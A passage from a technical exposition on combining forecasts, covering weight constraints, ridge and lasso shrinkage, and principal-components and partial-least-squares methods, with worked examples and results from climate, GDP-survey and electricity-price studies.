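Setting C's weight to zero and rescaling the others does not give the constrained optimum, because removing C changes the best balance between A and B. At the optimum, the combined error has a covariance of 3.33 with each of A's and B's errors and 4.33 with C's, so moving any weight to C would raise the MSE.

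Zou and colleagues connect this constraint to a result that Jagannathan and Ma proved for share portfolios in 2003. If we subtract 1 from each of C's covariances and 2 from its variance, and allow negative weights again, the optimal weights are 0.67, 0.33 and 0, the same as under the ban. Banning negative weights is thus equivalent to assuming that C's errors are less correlated with the others' than they were in the record. This helps if the high covariances arose by chance in a short record, but if they were real, it gives up a gain, here the difference between 3.00 and 3.33.

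The evidence from economics for banning negative weights is fairly good. According to Wang and colleagues, Gunter (1992) and Aksu and Gunter (1992) found that regressions with non-negative weights were at least as accurate and robust as the equal-weight average, and better than the other regressions they tried.

### Bias, variance and zero weights

Zou and colleagues prove several results about these constraints, assuming that the expected outcome is an exact linear combination of the forecasts. If that combination needs an intercept, only the regression that includes one is unbiased. If it doesn't, bias is lowest with free weights, higher with either constraint alone, and highest with both. They use an approximation to derive part of this ordering, because the non-negative fits have no closed-form solution.

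Variance tends to show the opposite pattern. For the three regressions that have formulas, they prove that variance is highest with free weights and an intercept, lower without the intercept, and lowest when the weights sum to one. For non-negative weights they give only upper bounds, which are too loose to be much practical use. With two forecasts of about 100, as in the retailer's case, the bound on the variance under both constraints is about 20,000.

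The fitted weights are unique if no forecast is an exact linear combination of the others. Fits with non-negative weights can be *sparse*, meaning that some weights are exactly zero. This often happens when the unrestricted solution has a negative weight. Unrestricted weights, and weights that only have to sum to one, are almost never exactly zero.

Zou and colleagues also ran simulations with 42 predictors and a record of 10,000 periods. These are the MSEs on new data for five of their sixteen scenarios:

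| Predictors | Component models | Free weights | Sum to one | Non-negative | Non-negative and sum to one |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal, independent | Separate predictors | 1.02 | 1.06 | 1.02 | 6.18 |
| Normal, correlated | Shared predictors | 1.29 | 2.59 | 1.30 | 2.26 |
| Heavy-tailed, independent | Separate predictors | 21.9 | 24.6 | 20.6 | 25.2 |
| Heavy-tailed, independent | Shared predictors | 483 | 397 | 22.6 | 28.7 |
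| Heavy-tailed, correlated | Shared predictors | 60.0 | 153.8 | 5.9 | 6.8 |

Non-negative weights with no fixed sum were the best of these four, or within 1.5% of the best, in all sixteen scenarios. But the design favours them. In the first row, eleven models each use about four of the predictors, so a good combination has to add up their separate contributions, with weights that sum to far more than one. Imposing both constraints makes that impossible. Survey forecasters each try to predict the whole outcome, so a sum near one is much more reasonable for them.

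The heavy-tailed rows also need careful interpretation, because their predictors have infinite variance and a few extreme values can dominate the MSE. The simulations use 10,000 periods, so they provide little evidence about the short records for which forecasters usually want constraints.

### Ridge regression and its three targets

Ridge regression allows any weights but charges for their distance from a target. With wᵢ⁰ for the target weight of forecast i, it minimises

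$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Big(y_t-\sum_i w_i f_{it}\Big)^2+\lambda\sum_i\left(w_i-w_i^0\right)^2$$

The first part is the sum of squared errors, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The solution is

$$\mathbf{w}=(F'F+\lambda I)^{-1}(F'\mathbf{y}+\lambda\mathbf{w}^0)$$

where I is a matrix with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. With λ = 0 this is ordinary least squares, and as λ grows the weights approach the target. Peña and van den Dool compare three targets:

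| Target | Weights under a very large penalty | Combined forecast at that limit |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | Zero, or the long-run average if the data are departures from it |
| Equal weights | 1/m | The equal-weight average |
| Skill-based weights | Larger for forecasts with a better record | A weighted average that ignores similarity |

Shrinking the weights towards zero suits climate data measured as departures from normal, because the combined forecast approaches normal conditions as the penalty grows. For the retailer, it would be a strange choice in a regression without an intercept, since a large penalty would pull forecasts of about 100 towards zero. Adding an intercept and leaving it out of the penalty solves this, because the forecast then approaches average past demand.

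DelSole proposed the equal-weight target in 2007. A forecaster can implement it with ordinary ridge software, which shrinks the weights towards zero. The forecaster subtracts the equal-weight average from the outcome, uses ridge to regress the difference on the forecasts, and adds 1/m to each fitted weight.

To get skill-based weights, Peña and van den Dool regress the outcome on each forecast separately, set any negative slopes to zero, and rescale the rest to sum to one. These weights are close to those that forecasters at the US Climate Prediction Center assigned by judgement, but they don't account for overlap between forecasts. If A and B are identical and C is independent and equally skilful, A and B together get two thirds of the weight. Lowering the penalty from a very high value makes the regression gradually adjust for this overlap.

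A shrinkage target can depend on more than past accuracy. Su, Guo and Zhang (2026), in *Regularized Ensemble Forecasting for Learning Weights from Historical and Current Forecasts*, propose a regularised method that also uses the current forecasts to set the weights.

If the weights must sum to one, ridge towards equal weights has a simple interpretation. The penalty Σ(wᵢ − 1/m)² then equals Σwᵢ² − 1/m, so the effect is to add the same number to every error variance before applying the optimal-weight formula. For A, B and C from the earlier example, this gives:

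| Added to each variance | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.33 | −0.33 |
| 1 | 0.69 | 0.38 | −0.08 |
| 5 | 0.45 | 0.39 | 0.16 |
| 20 | 0.37 | 0.36 | 0.28 |
| No limit | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |

As the ridge penalty increases, C's negative weight shrinks to zero and then becomes increasingly positive, whereas a ban on negative weights leaves C's weight at zero. A strong ridge penalty therefore gives C a positive weight even if C is a poor forecast.

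### Why ridge stabilises the weights

Ridge adds λ to every eigenvalue of the matrix that least squares inverts. The condition number therefore falls from the ratio of the largest to the smallest eigenvalue to

$$\frac{\text{largest eigenvalue}+\lambda}{\text{smallest eigenvalue}+\lambda}$$

For the retailer's standardised forecasts, the eigenvalues are 1.98 and 0.019. Adding λ = 0.1 to both lowers the condition number from 102 to 17. In each direction, ridge keeps a fraction eigenvalue/(eigenvalue + λ) of the distance between the target and the least-squares solution. This fraction is 95% for the sum of the two forecasts, which the data determine well, but only 16% for their difference, which the data hardly determine.

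More stable weights do not guarantee a better forecast, though. For two forecasts, the expected loss is again the expected squared error in the weight times D, the variance of their difference. Suppose the optimal weight is 0.7 and the fitted weight has a standard error of 0.2. Equal weights and the fitted weight then both have an expected loss of 0.2²D = 0.04D. Moving the fitted weight halfway to one half is better than either, because it leaves a squared bias of 0.01 and a variance of 0.01, for an expected loss of 0.02D.

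### The target as a prior belief

In Bayesian terms, the target is what the forecaster believed about the weights before seeing the record. Suppose the belief about each weight is a normal distribution centred on the target with standard deviation τ, and the combined error is normal with variance σ². The most probable weights, given the record, are then the ridge weights with

$$\lambda=\frac{\sigma^2}{\tau^2}$$

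With an error variance of 3, a forecaster who expects each weight to be within about 0.2 of 1/m could set τ to 0.1 and λ to 300. The sum of squared errors grows with the length of the record while the penalty stays the same, so this prior belief gradually has less effect on the estimated weights.

Shrinking weights towards zero implies that each forecast is as likely to deserve a negative weight as a positive one, which is implausible for forecasts already chosen for their quality. Equal weights are a more plausible target, especially since Elliott and Liao estimate that optimal weights usually gain less than 5%. A hard constraint also fits this framework. Zou and colleagues explain that it corresponds to a prior that gives no probability to weights outside the permitted region. Banning negative weights therefore means treating them as impossible, however much data there is.

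Wang and colleagues describe a related scheme by Clemen and Winkler that puts the prior on the covariance matrix of the errors. It averages the inverse of a prior matrix with the inverse of the estimated one, so that the prior counts as a chosen number of extra periods of data. If every row of the prior matrix has the same sum, increasing that number moves the weights towards equality.

### Nine models of the Pacific

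Peña and van den Dool tested these methods on forecasts of monthly sea-surface temperature in the tropical Pacific from 1981 to 2001. Seven of their nine models came from the European DEMETER project. The other two, one physical and one statistical, were in use at the US National Centers for Environmental Prediction. The forecasts started in February, May, August and November and covered six months each. Each combination of starting month, lead time and place therefore had only 21 outcomes for fitting nine weights.

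The score was the *anomaly correlation*, the correlation between forecast and observed departures from normal. Unlike the MSE, it does not depend on the overall size of the forecast departures, so shrinking them all by the same factor does not improve a combination's score.

To test each year, they removed it and two other years chosen at random, then estimated the weights and the bias corrections from the remaining 18. Removing a single year can give misleading results for regression, so they removed three to reduce this problem.

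Unrestricted least squares had the highest correlation when it was fitted and scored on the same 21 years. On held-out years, its correlation was lower than that of most individual models. The correlation dropped much less for the ridge methods, but with a separate fit at every grid point they were only marginally better than the equal-weight average.

Peña and van den Dool then tried to enlarge the sample. One method was to pool each grid point with its eight neighbours and fit a single set of weights to all nine. The other used the separate runs of each model, which start from slightly different conditions, in place of their average. All runs of a model had to share one weight, so there were still nine weights to fit. This table shows how many of the 24 combinations of starting month and lead time each ridge method won against the equal-weight average:

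| Data used to fit the weights | Towards zero | Towards zero, two passes | Towards equal weights | Towards skill-based weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model averages, one grid point | 12 (50%) | 10 (42%) | 13 (54%) | 13 (54%) |
| Individual runs, 3 × 3 grid points | 20 (83%) | 18 (75%) | 22 (92%) | 22 (92%) |
| Individual runs, all points from 30°S to 30°N | 22 (92%) | 20 (83%) | 22 (92%) | 22 (92%) |

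Thirteen wins out of 24 is about what chance would give. Twenty-two is much more convincing, although the cases share the same years and use neighbouring lead times, so they are not independent. The wins were also small. Most of the improvement from ridge came in the western Pacific, where the models differed in skill and the regression could give less weight to the poor ones. In the central and eastern Pacific, all the models did well, so there was little to gain. In probability forecasts of warm, normal and cold conditions, ridge and the equal-weight average did about equally well over the whole region.

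The two-pass method dropped any model with a negative weight and refitted the rest. It had the fewest wins in every row. In some cases, dropping one group of models made the weights of others negative.

Pooling nine runs at nine grid points turns 18 rows of training data into 1,458. These contain far less information than 1,458 independent rows would, because neighbouring points have nearly the same temperature and the nine runs all share one outcome. Using individual runs also helps partly because each run differs from its model's average by noise that is largely unrelated to the noise in other models. This noise adds to the diagonal of the matrix that least squares inverts, just as λ does, so Peña and van den Dool suggest that using individual runs can be seen as a natural form of ridge regression.

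With model averages, extending the pool from 3 × 3 to 9 × 9 points brought no further improvement, probably because distant points need different weights. Purely skill-based weights did best of all the methods when fitted at single points, and pooling neighbours made them worse. Fitting these weights means estimating only one slope per model at a time, so pooling had less estimation error to remove.

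### Dropping some forecasts and equalising the rest

Ridge almost never removes a forecast, but the *lasso* can, because it penalises the absolute size of the weights, λΣ|wᵢ|, instead of their squares. Suppose least squares gives three uncorrelated, equally variable forecasts weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. A ridge penalty that halves them gives 0.3, 0.15 and 0.05. A lasso penalty that takes 0.15 off each gives 0.45, 0.15 and 0, since a weight that reaches zero stays there.

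Diebold and Shin (2018), in *Machine Learning for Regularized Survey Forecast Combination*, agree with the lasso's way of dropping forecasts but object to its pull on the survivors, which is also towards zero. They consider two alternatives:

| Method | Penalty | Effect of a stronger penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Lasso | λΣ\|wᵢ\| | Drops more forecasts, and eventually all of them |
| Egalitarian lasso | λΣ\|wᵢ − 1/m\| | Sets more weights to exactly 1/m, and eventually all of them |
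| Partially egalitarian lasso | λ₁Σ\|wᵢ\| + λ₂Σ\|wᵢ − 1/k\| | λ₁ drops forecasts, and λ₂ pulls the k survivors towards equality |

The last objective is hard to minimise because k, the number of non-zero weights, jumps whenever a weight reaches zero. Diebold and Shin therefore first select forecasts with the ordinary lasso, then either average those selected or fit new weights to them, shrinking the weights towards equality.

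They tested the methods on forecasts of euro-area GDP growth from the European Central Bank's survey, using the 23 forecasters who had responded most often and filling in the missing answers. They estimated the weights from at most the previous 20 quarters, so there were more forecasters than observations and ordinary least squares had no unique solution. The next table shows the root mean squared error (RMSE) for outcomes from late 2000 to the end of 2016.

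| Method | RMSE | Average number of forecasters used |
|---|---|---|
| Equal-weight average | 1.50 | 23 |
| Ridge towards zero | 1.51 | 23 |
| Ridge towards equal weights | 1.50 | 23 |
| Lasso | 1.52 | 2.7 |
| Egalitarian lasso | 1.50 | 23 |
| Lasso, then average the survivors | 1.40 | 3.0 |
| Best individual forecaster | 1.40 | 1 |
| Median individual forecaster | 1.53 | 1 |

For ridge towards equal weights, the best penalty was the largest one tried, so the method was practically the same as the equal-weight average. The two-step lasso lowered the RMSE from 1.50 to 1.40, or the MSE by about 13%. Fitting new weights in the second step with either egalitarian method also gave an RMSE of 1.40. The ordinary lasso kept about as few forecasters but did no better than the equal-weight average, which suggests that shrinking the weights towards zero cancelled the benefit of selecting forecasters.

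These results are better than any forecaster could have expected at the time. Diebold and Shin chose each penalty in hindsight, taking whichever of 200 values performed best on the test data, and measured errors against revised GDP figures from 2018. Even with this advantage, the difference between 1.40 and 1.50 was not statistically significant (p = 0.15).

They then dropped the penalty, which removed the need to tune it, and chose small groups of forecasters directly by averaging subsets. They report that these methods beat the equal-weight average and did about as well as the forecaster who turned out to be best.

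Non-negative weights that sum to one are a special case of the lasso. Their absolute values always add up to one, so adding a lasso penalty changes nothing. *Optimal Combination of Survey Forecasts* (Conflitti, De Mol and Giannone, 2015) uses this to explain why such weights are sparse and relatively stable, even with more forecasters than periods. In the example with A, B and C, the unrestricted weights of 1.00, 0.33 and −0.33 have absolute values that add up to 1.67. Requiring non-negative weights reduces the total to 1, the lowest possible for weights that sum to one. Unlike with the ordinary lasso, the forecaster cannot adjust how many forecasts receive non-zero weight. The paper applied these weights to the European Central Bank's survey, with the good out-of-sample results already described.

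### Choosing the penalty

The best penalty depends on how far the optimal weights are from the target. Forecasters don't know this distance, so they often choose the penalty by comparing several values with cross-validation. For the airline forecasts, leave-one-out cross-validation favours the largest possible penalty. The MSE is 169 with no penalty, 156 with a penalty that moves the full-record weight halfway to one half, and 150 at the equal-weight limit. But this result depends mostly on July, the same unusual month that dominated the choice of weight.

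For two forecasts, we can calculate how much tuning the penalty adds to the expected loss. Let d be the distance between the optimal weight and one half, measured in standard errors of the fitted weight. The best rule is to move the fitted weight 1/(1 + d²) of the way to one half. A forecaster who doesn't know d can estimate it from the fitted weight and use the same formula. The table shows the expected losses as multiples of the loss from fitting without a penalty, assuming the fitted weight is normally distributed.

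| Distance d | Equal weights | Fitted weight | Halfway between | Best shrinkage, d known | Shrinkage with d estimated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.47 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.31 | 0.20 | 0.56 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.78 |
| 2 | 4 | 1 | 1.25 | 0.80 | 1.18 |
| 3 | 9 | 1 | 2.50 | 0.90 | 1.24 |

With the ideal penalty, shrinkage is never worse than either baseline, but estimating the penalty brings back much of the loss that shrinkage is meant to remove. If equal weights are exactly right, the tuned combination still has almost half the estimation loss of the fitted weight. At a distance of one standard error, it achieves less than half of the possible improvement. Always shrinking halfway to equal weights does better than tuning in the first three rows, and beats both baselines when d is between about 0.6 and 1.7.

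The Pacific forecasts show the same difficulty. Peña and van den Dool raised the penalty in steps until the weights were stable and no longer clearly negative, which usually required a value below 0.5 on their scale. When they later plotted accuracy against the penalty for ridge towards skill-based weights, the best values were between about 0.6 and 2.0. The optimum was broad, so the exact value mattered little, but the penalties they had chosen for stability rather than accuracy were too small.

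They could see this only from the scores for the held-out years. DelSole had tried to find the most accurate penalty for each grid point using only the training years. That requires two layers of cross-validation, an inner one to choose the penalty and an outer one to test it on years not used to choose it. In this test, the tuned penalties did not improve skill.

Choosing between types of constraint raises the same problem. Zou and colleagues suggest splitting the data randomly into three parts: one to fit the component models, one to fit the weights under each constraint, and one to find which constraint gives the narrowest prediction interval. With 60 quarters, each part would have only 20. Random splitting also ignores the order of the periods, which can make the comparison too optimistic when errors persist from one quarter to the next.

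## Principal components: summarising many forecasts before the regression

Principal components regression replaces the m forecasts with a few weighted sums, the *principal components*, that capture most of their variation, and regresses the outcome on those alone. A forecaster with fifty forecasts and forty quarters of data can then fit two or three coefficients instead of fifty-one. Ridge regression shrinks every direction in which the forecasts vary, most strongly those with the least variation, whereas principal components regression leaves the directions it keeps unshrunk and drops the rest.

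### From forecasts to components and back

The procedure has five steps:

1. Subtract from each forecast its average over the training record. If wanted, also divide by its standard deviation sᵢ, so that every forecast has a variance of 1. Call the result zᵢₜ.
2. Find the eigenvectors of the covariance matrix of these values. The k-th eigenvector has entries vₖᵢ and defines the component pₖₜ = Σᵢ vₖᵢzᵢₜ, whose variance is the eigenvalue ℓₖ.
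3. Keep the K components with the largest variances.
4. Regress the outcome on these K components, with an intercept. The components are uncorrelated over the training record, so each slope is simply bₖ = cov(pₖ, y)/ℓₖ. Adding another component leaves the earlier slopes unchanged.
5. Convert the slopes into weights on the original forecasts:

$$w_i=\frac{1}{s_i}\sum_{k=1}^{K}b_k v_{ki},\qquad w_0=\bar y-\sum_i w_i\bar f_i$$

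Without scaling, sᵢ is 1. The result is an ordinary linear combination with an intercept, and its weights need not sum to one.

Scaling can matter a good deal. In the earlier example, the forecast that runs 6 too low has a variance of 104, and the wide one that overreacts has a variance of 416. Without scaling, the wide forecast dominates the first component because it varies more. A regression on that component gives it a weight of 0.40 and the other forecast 0.19, with an MSE of 2.5. With scaling, the first component alone gives the wide forecast a weight of 0.25 and the other 0.50, and the MSE is 1.0, the same as for the full least-squares combination. Scaling does not always work this well, but a large variance is a poor reason to give a forecast more influence.

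For the retailer's four months, regression on one scaled component gives an intercept of −9.8 and weights of 0.54 on A and 0.56 on B. The in-sample MSE is 1.01, compared with 1 for least squares, so dropping the second component barely worsens the fit. Under leave-one-out cross-validation the MSE is 8.6, about half the 16 of least squares. The equal-weight average still does better, with an MSE of 3, because even two coefficients are a lot to estimate from the three months left in each fit.

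### Ten similar forecasts

Suppose ten forecasts have equal variances and every pair has a correlation of 0.9. After scaling, the largest eigenvalue is 1 + 9 × 0.9 = 9.1 and the other nine are all 0.1. The eigenvalues add up to ten, so the first component accounts for 91% of the variance. Its eigenvector has ten equal entries, so the component is a multiple of the equal-weight average minus its mean. Using only this component (K = 1) therefore gives the same fit as the two-coefficient regression on the average. With 40 periods, the estimation penalty is about 5%, compared with about 27% for the full regression, each relative to its own best fit.

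There is no sensible second component in this case. The other nine eigenvalues are equal, so any contrast between forecasts (a weighted sum whose weights add up to zero) has as much variance as any other. In a real record, the estimates of these nine eigenvalues would differ by chance. With 40 periods of normally distributed data, the largest would typically be near 0.19 and the smallest near 0.03, and software would rank them even though the order is meaningless.

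### How many components to keep

K can range from zero, which gives the past average of the outcome as the forecast, to m, which gives the least-squares combination. Merz and Pazzani (1999), in *A Principal Components Approach to Combining Regression Estimates*, describe this range as a continuum of regularised weights. Their method, PCR\*, picks a point on this continuum. They used it to combine predictions from machine-learned models, which tend to be highly correlated when the models are trained on the same data. Across a collection of prediction problems, PCR\* was the most robust of the combining methods they compared, and it handled the correlation without discarding any model.

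Many users keep enough components to explain a fixed share of the variance, such as 90%, or stop at the "elbow" where a plot of the eigenvalues flattens out. Both rules are risky for forecasts. Nearly all the variation in a set of good forecasts comes from the outcome they all track, so the rules tend to keep only one component, even if the disagreements between forecasts are useful.

Information criteria use the outcome to select components, keeping one only if it improves the fit by more than the penalty for an extra coefficient. With T periods, a component must lower the sum of squared errors by about (ln T)/T under the Bayesian information criterion (BIC) and about 2/T under the Akaike criterion (AIC). With 40 periods, these thresholds are 9% and 5%. A component with no value would lower the sum by about 2.5% on average, so some useless components will be kept, especially under AIC. Cross-validation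 is another option, but each round must repeat the scaling and the extraction of components without the held-out periods.

The number of components, K, must be large enough for the combination to give better forecasts more weight. But if K is too large, the regression uses directions in which the forecasts hardly differ, and the implied weights become as unstable as those of least squares.

### When the discarded component is the useful one

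The method's main weakness is its third step, which ranks components by how much of the variation in the forecasts they explain, without using the outcome. A component that explains little of this variation may still capture disagreement between forecasts that helps predict the outcome.

In Granger's example of pooled information, weights of 1, 1 and −1 recovered the outcome exactly from two forecasts with private signals and a third with only the shared one. Suppose the shared signal has a variance of 100 and each private signal a variance of 1. The unscaled components are then as follows:

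| Component | Roughly measures | Share of variance | MSE when kept with those above it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The average of the three forecasts | 99.56% | 0.89 |
| 2 | Forecast 1 minus forecast 2 | 0.33% | 0.89 |
| 3 | Forecasts 1 and 2 minus twice forecast 3 | 0.11% | 0 |

The first component has an MSE of 0.89, the same as the equal-weight average. The second doesn't help predict the outcome, which depends on the sum of the private signals, not their difference. The third contains all the remaining information, but any rule that selects components by variance would drop it first.

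*Partial least squares* is the usual remedy for this problem. It builds its first component by weighting each centred forecast by its covariance with the outcome. For the second, it weights the forecasts by their covariance with the part of the outcome that the first component leaves unexplained, and so on. In the example, the covariances with the outcome are 101, 101 and 100, so the first component is again close to the average. The remaining covariances are 0.22, 0.22 and −0.44. The second component is therefore the useful contrast, and two components are enough to bring the MSE to zero.

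Those remaining covariances are small, though, and a forecaster has to estimate them. If the outcome also contained an unforecastable shock with a variance of 9, chance could easily give the outcome a covariance of about 0.5 with the worthless contrast between forecasts 1 and 2 over 40 periods, which is nearly as large as the real signal. Using the outcome to choose the components therefore brings back some of the estimation error the method was meant to avoid.

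### Eigenvectors of the errors

Hsiao and Wan (2014), in *Is there an optimal forecast combination?*, use a method that is easy to confuse with principal components regression because it also involves eigenvectors. They start from the forecast errors and find the weights that minimise the MSE of the combined error when the squared weights, rather than the weights themselves, must sum to one. Zou and colleagues note that this constraint allows the search to consider weight vectors in every direction. The solutions are eigenvectors of the matrix of mean squared errors and cross-products, and the method does not regress on components.

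The method rescales each eigenvector so that its weights sum to one, then chooses the one with the lowest MSE after rescaling. The eigenvector with the smallest eigenvalue gives the weighted sum of errors with the least variation, but its original weights may sum to nearly zero. The outcome then cancels out, leaving no usable forecast. For ten forecasts whose errors have equal variances and equal correlations, only the equal-weight average can be rescaled, because the weights in the other eigenvectors sum to zero.

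Rescaled eigenvector weights can perform poorly when the forecasts have unequal error variances. Take two unbiased forecasts with error variances of 4 and 9 and a covariance of 2. After rescaling, one eigenvector gives weights of 1.54 and −0.54, with an MSE of 8.8. The other gives 0.26 and 0.74, putting most of the weight on the worse forecast, with an MSE of 6.0. Equal weights have an MSE of 4.25, and the optimal sum-to-one weights have an MSE of 3.56. No rescaled eigenvector could beat those optimal weights if the true error matrix were known, so any advantage of the method must come from greater stability in finite samples.

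Hsiao and Wan also give a version that first removes each forecast's average error and another that trims the set of forecasts. They work out when the eigenvector approach coincides with regression and when the equal-weight average is optimal. For short records, they add an equal-weight average with its mean and scale corrected, the same idea as the two-coefficient regression above. They compare the methods in simulations and on US output growth and the excess return on shares.

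### Economic forecasts

Chan, Stock and Watson (1999), in *A dynamic factor model framework for forecast combination*, gave principal components a better justification than collinearity. They treat each forecast as a response to the best possible forecast, μₜ, plus noise of its own:

$$f_{it}=\lambda_i\mu_t+e_{it}$$

If the noise is not too strongly correlated across forecasts, the first principal component of a large set of forecasts is a good estimate of μₜ, up to scale. One regression slope then sets the scale, and a second component should be unnecessary.

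They tested this on simulated data, with 10,000 repetitions for each setting. The table gives each MSE relative to that of a forecaster who knows μₜ, for training records of 100 periods. In the last three rows, the forecasts respond too weakly on average and to differing degrees.

| Average response λ | Forecasts | Equal-weight average | Least squares | One component | Best possible weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
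| 1.0 | 2 | 1.51 | 1.37 | 1.36 | 1.34 |
| 1.0 | 10 | 1.10 | 1.22 | 1.10 | 1.09 |
| 1.0 | 30 | 1.03 | 1.48 | 1.04 | 1.03 |
| 0.6 | 2 | 1.68 | 1.62 | 1.62 | 1.59 |
| 0.6 | 10 | 1.26 | 1.34 | 1.23 | 1.21 |
| 0.6 | 30 | 1.19 | 1.55 | 1.09 | 1.08 |

The component beats least squares easily once there are ten forecasts, or one for every ten periods. Its advantage over the equal-weight average comes mostly from scaling. With two noisy forecasts and a response of 1, the best weights are one third each, so an average with weights of one half varies too much. With thirty forecasts and a response of 0.6, the equal-weight average varies too little. A plain regression on that average would also have corrected the scale. Under the model's formula, it would have scored about 1.10 in the last row, practically the same as the component.

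Results were weaker on real data. Chan and colleagues took 215 monthly US economic series and produced 49 forecasts of each, mostly from autoregressions and neural networks. They computed combinations from 1972 onwards, starting with about two forecasts for every month of training data. By the end of 1996 there were more than 300 months of data, or about one forecast for every six or seven months. They capped the most extreme forecasts before calculating the average losses in the table, which are relative to an autoregression on the last four values.

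| Method | 1 month ahead | 6 months ahead | 12 months ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal-weight average | 0.946 | 0.874 | 0.775 |
| Best individual model, chosen in hindsight | 0.987 | 0.945 | 0.862 |
| Strong ridge towards equal weights | 0.966 | 0.934 | 0.868 |
| One component | 0.975 | 0.978 | 1.014 |
| Two components | 0.977 | 1.007 | 1.048 |
| Close approximation to least squares | 1.805 | 2.025 | 1.865 |

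Some of the 49 methods occasionally gave identical forecasts, so least squares had to be approximated with a tiny ridge penalty. At every horizon, regression on one principal component did far better than that approximation but worse than the equal-weight average. Twelve months ahead, its loss was 31% higher than that of the equal-weight average.

Chan and colleagues could not fully explain this. They doubted that changing responses were the cause, since the method had handled those in the simulations, and suggested that the forecasts' own noise might be strongly correlated. The intercept and slope are another likely cause. Many of the series were in levels or logarithms, and the method extracted its components without centring. For a series far from zero, the first eigenvector then gives almost exactly equal weights, so the one-component forecast differs from the average mainly in its fitted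 level and scale. A fitted slope can cause large errors when the level of a series moves, as in the earlier demand example.

Guerard and Clemen had already reported a similar result in 1989. They used latent root regression, a close relative of principal components regression, to combine forecasts of US output, and the equal-weight average did better.

Poncela, Rodríguez and colleagues (2011), in *Forecast combination through dimension reduction techniques*, had more success with the US Survey of Professional Forecasters. Principal components, factor analysis and partial least squares performed about equally well, and better than the equal-weight average and least-squares combinations. The data covered 1991 to 2008, at most 72 quarters for fitting and testing together. Partial least squares uses the outcome to choose components, so its lack of a clear lead suggests that doing so helped little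 here. They also tried sliced inverse regression, another method that uses the outcome, and found that it did either very well or very badly.

### Hundreds of electricity-price forecasts

The clearest improvements over the equal-weight average come from electricity prices, where the forecasts are unusually numerous and alike. In *PCA Forecast Averaging*, Maciejowska, Uniejewski and Serafin (2020) fitted the same regression model to the most recent 56 days, 57 days and so on up to 728 days, which gave 673 forecasts of each hourly price. Short windows adapt more quickly than long ones but give noisier forecasts. Forecasts from windows of 727 and 728 days are almost identical.

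Their version of the algorithm changes the first step. For each hour they calculate the mean μₜ and standard deviation σₜ *across the 673 forecasts*, and use these to standardise both the forecasts and the price. The final forecast is

$$\hat y_t=\mu_t+\sigma_t\Big(a+\sum_{k=1}^{K}b_k p_{kt}\Big)$$

Here μₜ is the equal-weight average, and the components describe only the pattern of disagreement around it. If the intercept and slopes are all zero, the combined forecast is the average. The implied weights always sum to one. With K = 1, this method adds one correction to the average, whereas the standard method fits a scale to it. Dividing the price by σₜ also gives more weight in the regression to hours in which the forecasts nearly agree.

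Maciejowska and colleagues tried this on one model of day-ahead prices and two of intraday prices. They scored the forecasts by mean absolute error (MAE), the average size of the misses:

| Method | Day-ahead | Intraday, first model | Intraday, second model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best single window, chosen in hindsight | 5.041 | 7.584 | 4.974 |
| Equal-weight average of all 673 | 5.062 | 7.437 | 5.011 |
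| Equal-weight average of six windows | 4.875 | 7.464 | 5.135 |
| One component | 4.888 | 7.425 | 5.004 |
| Four components | 4.847 | 7.487 | 5.000 |

For day-ahead prices, four components lowered the error by 4% compared with the equal-weight average and beat the best single window. For intraday prices, the differences from the average were below 1% in either direction. In the second intraday model, the longest window alone beat every combination. Maciejowska and colleagues attribute this to a well-specified model whose coefficients stay valid over the whole two years, so shorter windows only add noise.

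Uniejewski and Maciejowska (2022), in *LASSO Principal Component Averaging*, extended the test to day-ahead prices in four markets. They fitted the combinations on the previous 182 days and tested them on 916 days from June 2017 to the end of 2019. They had 3.7 forecasts for each day of training data, or about one for every 6.5 hourly prices. Prices within a day are closely related, so the effective number of observations lies somewhere between the number of days and the number of hourly prices.

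Their new method extracts 20 components and applies the lasso to the slopes, which drops some components and shrinks the rest. These are the MAEs, with BIC or AIC setting the lasso penalty:

| Method | Germany | Nordic countries | Spain | US (PJM) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best single window, chosen in hindsight | 5.139 | 2.159 | 3.100 | 3.299 |
| Equal-weight average of all 673 | 5.275 | 2.068 | 3.021 | 3.270 |
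| Equal-weight average of six windows | 5.059 | 1.970 | 2.917 | 3.206 |
| 1 component | 5.030 | 2.025 | 2.963 | 3.269 |
| 5 components | 5.007 | 1.980 | 2.913 | 3.220 |
| 20 components | 5.080 | 2.069 | 2.944 | 3.278 |
| Lasso on 673 forecasts, BIC | 5.005 | 1.989 | 2.898 | 3.259 |
| Lasso on 673 forecasts, AIC | 5.853 | 2.304 | 3.285 | 3.998 |
| Lasso on 20 components, BIC | 4.923 | 1.979 | 2.924 | 3.217 |

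Five components beat both one and twenty in every market, so K can be too small or too large. But even the worse values of K roughly matched or beat the equal-weight average. The lasso on the raw forecasts was much more fragile. With AIC, it was the worst method in the table in every market, and it took about 900 times as much computing time as the lasso on components.

Uniejewski and Maciejowska also used the lasso only to select components and then refitted the slopes by least squares. This did worse on average than keeping the shrunken slopes, and slightly worse than ordinary principal components with K chosen by BIC. They concluded that shrinkage mattered more than selection.

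The lasso on components lowered the error by 1.6% to 6.7% compared with the equal-weight average of all 673 forecasts. However, a plain average of the forecasts from six windows (56, 84, 112, 714, 721 and 728 days) was slightly better than the lasso in three of the four markets. Earlier studies of electricity prices had proposed these windows, so the choice relied on prior experience, and they did badly in the second intraday model of 2020. Still, most of the improvement over the full average seems to come from reducing the weight on long windows. More than half of the 673 windows are longer than a year, and their nearly identical forecasts dominate the full average, much as the near-copies do in Elliott and Liao's worst case.

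The approach has since spread to probability forecasts: *Probabilistic forecasting with a hybrid Factor-QRA approach* (2023) carries it over to electricity trading.

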